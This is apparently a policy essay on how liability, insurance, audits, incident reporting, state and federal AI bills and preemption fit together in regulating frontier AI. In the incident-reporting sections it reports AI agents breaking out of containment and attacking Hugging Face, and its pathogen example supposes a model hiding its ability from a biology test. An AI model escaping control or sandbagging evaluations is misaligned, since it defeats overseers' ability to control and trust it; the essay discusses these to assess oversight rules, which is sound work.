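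Liability also adapts to new technology more easily than detailed rules do. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a regulator has to keep updating its requirements, while courts can apply the duty of reasonable care to whatever caused the harm. They also think many courts in different states would be harder for companies to influence than one agency, although industries have often lobbied legislatures to limit liability.

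Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, propose making liability the key means of regulating AI. They criticise a draft of the EU AI Act that would have required data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A developer can't know that its data contain no errors unless it already knows the truth, and good data go out of date as the world changes. The draft also relied on human oversight, although people are too slow to check every output of a large system. Under liability, by contrast, a company would need to know what data it had used and how to retrain the system after a breach of the law. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide responsibility between the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, depending on the source of the harm. (The EU abandoned a separate proposal for an AI liability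 directive in early 2025.)

Their criticism is strongest against rules that no company could fully obey. Developers can comply with a duty to report incidents or admit an auditor, so the case for replacing those components has to show that liability would work well enough without them.

### Where liability falls short

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability can supplement regulation but can't adequately replace it. If they had to choose one for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. They still value liability as a stopgap, because a robust federal regime may take years to arrive.

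Tort liability has limits besides the difficulty of collecting damages and tracing harm. Even when a company can pay, judges sometimes limit its liability for very large harms because they consider such large damages unfair. Some harms, such as election interference, may not cause the physical injury or property damage that tort law covers best.

A developer's liability for misuse by customers is also uncertain. A court may decide that the developer isn't responsible for a crime it couldn't have foreseen. Developers have publicly warned that people could misuse their models, which makes such crimes easier to call foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. States have differed in how they treat those manufacturers, and they could also differ in how they treat AI developers.

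Courts also work slowly. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims end in a settlement that sets no precedent. A developer could release several generations of models before learning whether it had handled the first with reasonable care. The prospect of a long lawsuit may still make the developer more careful, but gives it little guidance about which precautions to take.

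Liability can even leave the most important decisions to the company with the worst judgment. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each estimates the danger separately. The one with the lowest estimate fears lawsuits least and is the most likely to release its model, even if the other four are right to wait. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. They recommend requiring all developers of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever they think of the risk. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, since an overconfident company would still expect to pay little.

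### What courts need from the other components

A court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and the other components supply much of the evidence. If a company has broken a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Ignoring an industry safety standard also counts against the company. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can therefore have legal force even if no law requires them.

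In the pathogen case, the biology scores would make it hard for the company to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm, and the auditor's report would show that the filters were off. Without such evidence, judges and juries would depend more on expert witnesses, many of whom may have close professional ties to the developers.

Liability supports the other components in return. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of paying damages gives companies another reason to obey safety rules, which is especially useful where regulators have trouble detecting violations. Courts usually treat following the rules as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so companies have some reason to do more.

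The threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for dangers as well as from reporting incidents. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both effects are plausible, because documentation can also be evidence against a careless company. The companies that most need testing may therefore have the strongest reason to avoid it. Legislators can respond by requiring the tests, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, but they would then be adding an evaluation requirement to make liability work better.

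### What insurers need

Insurance could turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. Suppose a careful developer would cost its insurer an expected $10 million a year and a careless one $30 million. If the insurer can tell them apart, the careless developer can save $20 million a year in premiums by becoming careful. If it can't, it might charge both $20 million, and neither would lower its premium by improving.

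*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When insurers can't, it can weaken customers' incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for harm that they would otherwise have to cover.

Insurers have struggled to make such judgments about cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describe the problems they faced:

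- Companies kept most cyberattacks secret. Early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those.
- Attackers changed their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums.
- Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount.
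- Insurers often didn't know which protections worked. Lawyers investigating an attack sometimes didn't want a record of the safeguards in place, in case someone used it in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be at least as hard to insure. Companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and a victim may not know that AI was involved. One flaw in a widely used model could also cause many customers to lose more at once than insurers could cover. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will do better with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count.

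Cyber insurance is an imperfect comparison because a cyber insurer may have thousands of customers, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few and could inspect each closely. But so few developers provide little data on how often serious accidents happen, and most insurers lack the expertise to inspect them. Because insurers need better data, Schwarcz and Wolff think California was wise to emphasise reporting over liability in SB 53. In their view, the United States lost about twenty years of useful data by leaving insurers to learn about cyberattacks on their own.

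### Trading liability for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes the reverse, replacing part of liability with standards and audits. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. Each body would audit its developers once a year. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbor from tort liability when other people misuse their models.

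| Situation | Uncertified developer | Certified developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carelessness lets a customer misuse a model | Victims may be able to sue | Victims can't sue the developer |
| The developer is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Victims may be able to sue | Same |
| A model escapes during the developer's own tests | Victims may be able to sue | Same |
| Standards and a yearly audit | Only if another law requires them | Required |

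In the pathogen case, the families could still sue a certified developer if they showed that leaving the filters off for three weeks was grossly negligent. If a court found only ordinary carelessness, they could sue the customer but not the developer.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks the misuses of general intelligence are too varied for developers to be held responsible for all of them. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another is more to blame. Without his plan, juries with no expertise in AI might set the first real safety standards through a series of unusual cases.

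Economic theory gives this argument some support. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make errors, the risk of lawsuits discourages useful activity. They conclude that companies that meet a safety standard should face no liability in some situations and only smaller penalties in others.

The comparison with utilities is weaker. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a power company can't block only the criminal uses of its electricity. As Ball acknowledges, many of the industries with this liability protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their history therefore better supports replacing liability with regulation than simply removing liability.

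Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that a safe harbor would give developers less reason to do more than the standard requires. Safety practices could then stop improving while researchers are still learning what works. In Shavell's example, the regulator could lower required spending from $86.12 to $70 only because liability led the more dangerous parties to spend more than required. Without liability, the standard would have to be stricter, so certifiers would need to demand more of developers than a regulator would if victims could still sue.

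Developers would also choose their own certifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors, and might prefer lenient ones. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the safe harbor for every developer it had certified. That gives developers a good reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. But the commission would first have to discover the negligence, and it might hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits because of one certifier's failure.

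Joining is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail the audit can stay out and remain liable. Liability would then be the plan's only control on the developers least able to meet the standards. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could limit the safe harbor to smaller harms, such as those involving less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still face the threat of lawsuits over very large harms that a rich developer could pay for.

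### Evidence from vaccines and medical devices

Victims can still receive compensation under a safe harbor. The US created a separate compensation programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits made it hard for manufacturers to get insurance. Ball cites estimates that about 85 percent of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. These figures suggest that such a programme can compensate victims more cheaply than the courts do, but they don't measure changes in vaccine safety.

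Medical devices provide a better test of how liability affects companies' behaviour, because the Supreme Court reduced liability while regulation stayed in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the court ruled 8 to 1 in 2008 that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) premarket approval protects a device's manufacturer from certain lawsuits under state law. For example, patients can't sue for negligent design, testing or labelling if their claim would impose requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them.

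*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) compared device approvals before and after the ruling. Approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk categories. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with some liability having moved from manufacturers to doctors.

If FDA approval had already done everything that liability did, removing liability should have changed little. The increase suggests that the threat of lawsuits had deterred manufacturers from selling some high-risk devices. It doesn't show whether patients were better off, since the additional devices could have been valuable treatments, unnecessary dangers or a mix.

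A safe harbor for AI could have a larger effect. The FDA must approve these devices before companies can sell them, but developers can release a frontier model without approval from any American regulator. Under Ball's plan, a private certifier would examine the developer once a year, and the quality of that audit would therefore matter much more.

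## What happened when lawmakers took components out?

When the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over medical devices, device regulation was already in force, so economists could compare approvals before and after. Lawmakers have usually cut components from AI bills before the bills took effect, so there is no period with those components in place to compare with. Most claims about the effects of these cuts are therefore predictions. The clearest of the few observed effects comes from California.

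### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

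Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener followed with SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table draws on the text of the bills and a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

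| Component | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
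| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a model that cost $200 million in computation would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 kept the published safety framework, incident reporting and some whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make developers liable for harm their models cause.

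These cuts addressed the objections of companies that had opposed SB 1047, but not the objection in the veto message. SB 53 still applies only to models above a computation threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so it can miss a small, specialised model just as easily as SB 1047 could have.

### The audit and whistleblower cuts

In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 to require yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers had removed the requirement by September. The committee's later analysis lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a higher revenue threshold for large developers.

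It isn't clear that the bill needed this change to pass. The committee had approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before the cut. Afterwards the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). But SB 1047 had also passed both houses before Governor Newsom vetoed it, so Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. The votes don't show whether Newsom would have accepted an audit that began in 2030. Shortly after the cut, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that the change made OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation look even weaker.

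The whistleblower clause also became narrower. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, protected any employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a critical risk, or that the developer had misled people about how it managed such risks. The final law protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

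In the pathogen case, the engineer on the safety team would still be covered, but a sales engineer who switched off the filters at a customer's request and later reported it might not be. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law, but leaving the filters off might violate only a voluntary policy.

These cuts are likely to make SB 53's remaining components less credible, because readers of a safety framework have no auditor's check to rely on and fewer employees can safely report a breach.

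It is too early to test this prediction. The audits cut from California's SB 53 would have begun in 2030, so cutting them can't yet have let any breach go unnoticed. The cut may have discouraged people from starting audit firms, though Illinois has since passed an audit requirement that begins in 2028. If that law survives, audits will begin two years earlier than they would have under SB 53.

The rules on incidents offer something closer to an observed effect. Under SB 1047, an event counted as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved something such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California concluded that SB 53 did not require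 a report. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within three days, although its lawyers could have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had increased.

Even in this case the effect on safety is uncertain, because the attack became public anyway. Because of the narrower definition, the state received no formal report and may have missed some details, but it already knew about the attack. It could miss much more when an incident stays secret.

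### New York's RAISE Act

Part of this happened again in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban was the closest the bill came to a duty of care. It applied before anyone was hurt, and the attorney general could have gone to court to enforce it.

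Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced much of its text with language from SB 53.

- The ban on unreasonably risky releases disappeared.
- The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.
- The definition of a reportable incident, which had resembled SB 1047's, became California's narrower one.
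- The 72-hour deadline stayed.
- The state gained an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The audit requirement had also been removed during the negotiations. Hochul defended the changes by arguing that New York and California should share one benchmark, because companies would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules for the same models.

These changes weakened the safety framework more than any other part. Under the June text, a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still break the law by releasing a dangerous model. The amended text removed that ban, so following a weak framework is now mostly enough to comply. The new office is a gain, and it may matter more than the ban if its staff learn enough to question a framework. The act doesn't apply until January 2027, so there are no effects to observe yet.

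Changing the definition of an incident had a second drawback. By copying California's definition, New York spared companies a duplicate rule but also removed a backup. If New York had kept its own definition, the attack on Hugging Face would have shown only that California's rule was too narrow, and New York would have received reports of similar events from 2027.

### Europe's missing companion law

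The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. The Act would reduce the risk of harm, and the directive would help people get compensation when harm happened anyway. The Commission's explanatory memorandum described safety rules and liability as reinforcing each other, in other words, as complements.

The directive would have made negligence easier to prove, without making developers strictly liable. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If the victim then showed that the company had broken certain duties, including some in the AI Act, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

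The records that the AI Act requires would have become evidence in private lawsuits, and those who broke the Act would have risked paying damages as well as fines.

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its yearly work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, because it foresaw no agreement among lawmakers. Companies had also argued that the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive already covered the subject. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal and predicted that it would create legal uncertainty and so favour large technology companies.

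The Product Liability Directive replaces part of what Europe lost. It treats software as a product, lets courts order disclosure of evidence, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products sold from December 9, 2026. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for harms such as discrimination by a hiring tool, and it doesn't cover companies that merely use a faulty system. Victims in those cases must rely on 27 different national laws.

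The directive never applied, so no one can observe the effect of withdrawing it. Even if lawmakers had adopted it, countries would have had years to write it into national law.

### Delays to the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The dates for the separate duties on general-purpose models, which apply to frontier developers, did not change.

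The Commission's reason for the delay was that the duties depended on technical standards, which were late. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following those standards, and without them each company would have had to guess what the Act required. The delay keeps the duties and the standards together, but it means a longer wait for both.

This delay would also have weakened the withdrawn directive. A victim can't rely on a breach of a duty that doesn't apply yet, so the easier route to compensation would have been partly unavailable until the end of 2027. Critics of the delay predict that systems nobody has checked will go on harming people. That is plausible, but without the delay the duties would have been enforced without standards, which might have achieved less than the critics hope.

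### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has so far neither added nor removed any components. On December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for oversight, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". But the competing proposals show which components their supporters would give up first.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Three senators have been negotiating a third bill but have not published any text.

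| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government licence for those who judge adequacy | Register and certify themselves | In dispute |
| New duty of care | No | None reported | Yes |
| Stopping a model | Commerce Department orders it, then the developer can object | Commerce must first persuade a court | Government power, with a role for courts |
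| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds of rules, and stops states from suspending models | Would override state laws |
| Status | In committee since July 23 | Anthropic has promised revisions | At a standstill in late September |

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. All frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and earned more than $5 billion over three years, must also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

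A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the safeguards. This assessment is new in American proposals of this kind. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the Illinois audit but fail the FRONTIER Act assessment.

The bill also fixes California's definition of an incident. It counts loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the bill has no whistleblower protection of its own and gives victims no new right to sue. A House Democrat has proposed a separate draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

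LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

Anthropic's draft would require developers to have outside evaluators but would not set standards for them. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result, and that they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

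Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that such auditors would "inevitably compete" to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the objection and agrees with it. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure under the old rules. The rule against paying for results doesn't remove that pressure, because a developer can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

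A licence gives an auditor something to lose. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Officials can also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. In the earlier example, rechecks alone were enough to make honesty more profitable if a caught auditor stood to lose $10 million, and losing a licence could cost that much in future business.

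Other parts of the FRONTIER Act weaken this incentive. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, though the government must write rules on conflicts of interest. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, so the incentive would depend almost entirely on the licence rather than on fear of lawsuits. The yearly compliance audit, unlike the verifier's assessment, needs no licence, so Bullock's objection applies to that part of the Act too.

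Licensing also takes time and could leave nobody qualified to do the work. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for a client. If officials set the standard too high for anyone to meet, or never finished the rules, the requirement would never take effect. Self-certification avoids this delay, which is an advantage if the alternative is no evaluation.

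Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He did not defend self-certification directly, but he said Anthropic would make clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That could answer Bullock if several states used the role well, though it would also bring back some of the differences between states that a federal law is supposed to end.

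### Who should be able to stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing at which the government has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

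Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department go to a federal court before blocking a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

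There are good reasons to limit the government's power. A president could threaten a company with an order to punish it for its politics or to win concessions in a dispute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called it a serious problem that officials might use laws written for other purposes to act against a developer without due process. Mowshowitz says this has already happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that the improvised action damaged relations with American allies. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard before officials can use it, but that the standard can't be so high that the power is never used.

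Mowshowitz takes the threat of abuse seriously but still wants the government to act first and argue afterwards, because some harms from frontier AI can't be undone. Suppose a court needs ten days to decide. Blocking a safe model for those ten days would cost $500 million, while leaving a dangerous one available would carry a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. Acting first is then better if the government is right more than a third of the time. If the court could decide in one day, both losses would fall by 90 percent, and whether the government acted first would matter much less.

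The FRONTIER Act limits abuse in other ways. The Secretary must explain each order in writing and send it to Congress within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Protection is weakest in the first weeks, because a developer generally can't ask a court to review a provisional order until a final one exists.

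Both versions depend on evaluations. An official can't show that a risk is imminent without knowing what the model can do, and Mowshowitz warns that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company. Lenient evaluators would therefore also weaken the blocking power. Anthropic's draft combines the least demanding rules for evaluators with the highest burden of proof for officials, and each choice makes the other more damaging.

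Anthropic's public position has since changed. In November, Amodei included testing, auditing and evaluators based inside the companies among his five principles for legislation. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than companies that make many small models. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this objection by exempting developers below its thresholds, but it therefore does not cover a dangerous model made by one of them.

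### The Senate's duty of care

A proposal under discussion in the Senate would restore a requirement that California and New York gave up. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

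That request would change how a duty of care works. A secretary who can ask for proof beforehand can act before anyone is hurt, which a court cannot, so the company's inability to pay for a catastrophe matters less. But officials would have to judge what counts as reasonable before any court had, and they would need evaluations and audits to do it. This is one reason the senators' dispute over who should run the safety tests matters so much.

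Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

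### Why preemption matters

All three federal proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. President Trump has wanted this since at least November 2025, when he declared that the country must have one federal standard. He followed with an executive order a month later. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will still take a bipartisan compromise.

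Preemption can remove several components at once. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July bill is narrower, covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but its preemption has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the preemption clause's targets.

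The clause also has no starting date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, before most of the federal duties.

| Component | Latest start under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Emergency orders | At once |
| Reports on new models | At once |
| Incident reporting | When the government opens a channel, due within 180 days |
| Safety frameworks and compliance audits | One year after enactment |
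| Licensed verifiers | One year after the first suitable licence |

For up to six months, California could no longer require an incident report, and the federal government might have no way to receive one. For up to a year, no American law would require developers to publish or follow a safety framework. A court might narrow the gap by deciding that SB 53 is not new, because the clause refers to state laws that impose "new" obligations, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Developers could also keep their frameworks voluntarily, and the European rules would still apply.

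In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology found a similar imbalance. OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors that the rest of its plan depended on.

Supporters of preemption have a strong argument about duplication. From 2027, a developer might have to report one incident to offices in California, New York and Illinois, under two different deadlines, and file separate disclosure statements in two states. Because the three laws share most of their definitions, the second and third reports add little information. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a House Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". A single office could also compare incidents across companies, and one strong set of rules would cover developers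 in states that have no such laws.

A uniform rule removes more of value where state laws differ. Illinois requires audits and the other two states don't. A state that learned from the attack on Hugging Face could also write a better definition of an incident without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act keeps some of this redundancy by letting state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue developers, but it does not let states write stronger rules on the subjects it covers. Federal officials could update the requirements for frameworks and verifiers, but they could only raise the computation and spending thresholds, not lower them to cover a smaller model that proved dangerous.

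Anthropic's draft is more rigid. Hashim reports that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Cimino answered that Anthropic supports preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the wording. He also said the draft includes preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation.

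The value of replacing state rules with federal ones depends on how long the gap between them lasts. Suppose, as an invented example, that state rules prevent 10 units of harm a year, and that stronger federal rules would prevent 30 but start 18 months after the state rules end. Over three years, the state rules alone would prevent 30 units and the federal rules 45, so Congress should pass the federal law despite the gap. If the federal rules took 30 months to start, they would prevent only 15 units over the same three years, half as many as the state rules. Keeping each state rule until its federal replacement was working would prevent 60 units in the first case and 40 in the second.

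The last option would leave companies with some duplicate requirements for a time, and Congress could write it into the FRONTIER Act by giving each part of the preemption clause its own starting date. History offers some hope that Congress will at least supply a replacement, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it doesn't typically override state law without a federal rule, and that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify doing so. But a federal rule that had been enacted and not yet implemented would also fit that pattern, and under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the state duties would end whether or not the Commerce Department had met its deadlines.

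## Does a partial regime lose legitimacy?

The comparison of state and federal rules covered only the harm each would prevent. A regime also needs legitimacy, which means that people have good reason to accept its decisions and trust the information it provides. Removing a component can reduce legitimacy even if it makes little difference to safety. A weak component can also lead people to trust a regime more than they should.

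### Where legitimacy comes from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a government's decisions. People may have had a say in them, usually through elected representatives (input legitimacy), or the decisions may solve problems people care about (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt, who like Scharpf writes mainly about the European Union, added a third reason, which is that officials may reach their decisions openly, competently and accountably (throughput legitimacy).

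Schmidt argued that public participation and good results can partly substitute for each other. Sound procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but secretive or corrupt procedure can discredit both.

So effectiveness is only one source of legitimacy, and a regime can be effective without having the others. The table shows two ways the invented pathogen case could have gone.

| | An open process with a bad test | A secret order that happens to be right |
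|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | An elected legislature, after public hearings | Three officials |
| How they decide | The law specifies a biology test, and auditors confirm that the company ran it | The officials phone the company and give no reasons |
| What results | The model recognises the test and hides its ability, and the company releases it | The company holds the model back, and nobody gets hurt |

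The open process doesn't protect anyone, although people had good reason to accept it until they learned that the test didn't work. The secret order protects everyone, but the company and the public can't tell whether it is an attempt to punish the company for its politics.

Results are also a poor guide to how well a regime prevents catastrophes. Suppose that a good regime leaves a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a poor one leaves a 1 percent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95 percent under the good regime and 90 percent under the poor one. An observer who initially thought the two regimes equally likely would, after ten such years, be only about 51 percent confident that the good one was in place. People therefore have to judge such a regime mostly by its procedures, and they have little evidence about those without audits, incident reports or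 published reasons.

The legal scholar Julia Black studied regimes in which many bodies share the work of regulating and none is in full control. Frontier AI is regulated this way, by three states, the federal government, the European Union, auditors and the developers themselves. Black pointed out that different groups judge a regulator by different standards, such as its legal authority, fairness, democratic basis or performance. What satisfies one group may put off another. For example, California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which makes the law more acceptable to companies that doubt officials' expertise but less acceptable to people who doubt the companies' motives.

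### The argument against half measures

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues criticise four common approaches in US policy: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, ethics codes, and giving individuals more control over their data. They call these half measures because they consider them too weak for the risks. Audits, assessments and certifications are often half measures too. Hartzog and colleagues argue that such measures provide "only a veneer of accountability" when lawmakers adopt them alone.

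The essay doesn't oppose all of these measures. It calls transparency "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build other rules on it, and says much the same of technical improvements. But it considers ethics codes ineffective without external legal constraints and sanctions. The essay is mostly about surveillance, discrimination and consumer protection, so some of its evidence applies only loosely to laws on catastrophic risk.

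The argument combines three claims: that half measures do too little, that they mislead the public, and that they make stronger law less likely. Any of these could be true without the others.

**Partial measures do too little.** Hartzog and colleagues draw on ten limits of transparency listed by the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. For example, seeing a problem doesn't give anyone the power to fix it, and a company can publish so much that readers miss the damaging part. Hartzog and colleagues also cite a 2023 California law that makes the state list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use. The list must describe the measures "in place, if any" against bias, but the law doesn't require agencies to take any.

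These examples show that disclosure leaves much undone, but it may still achieve something, and the essay itself says that many transparency bills are sound policy. New York City's law on hiring software is better evidence of how little a disclosure duty can achieve when nobody enforces it.

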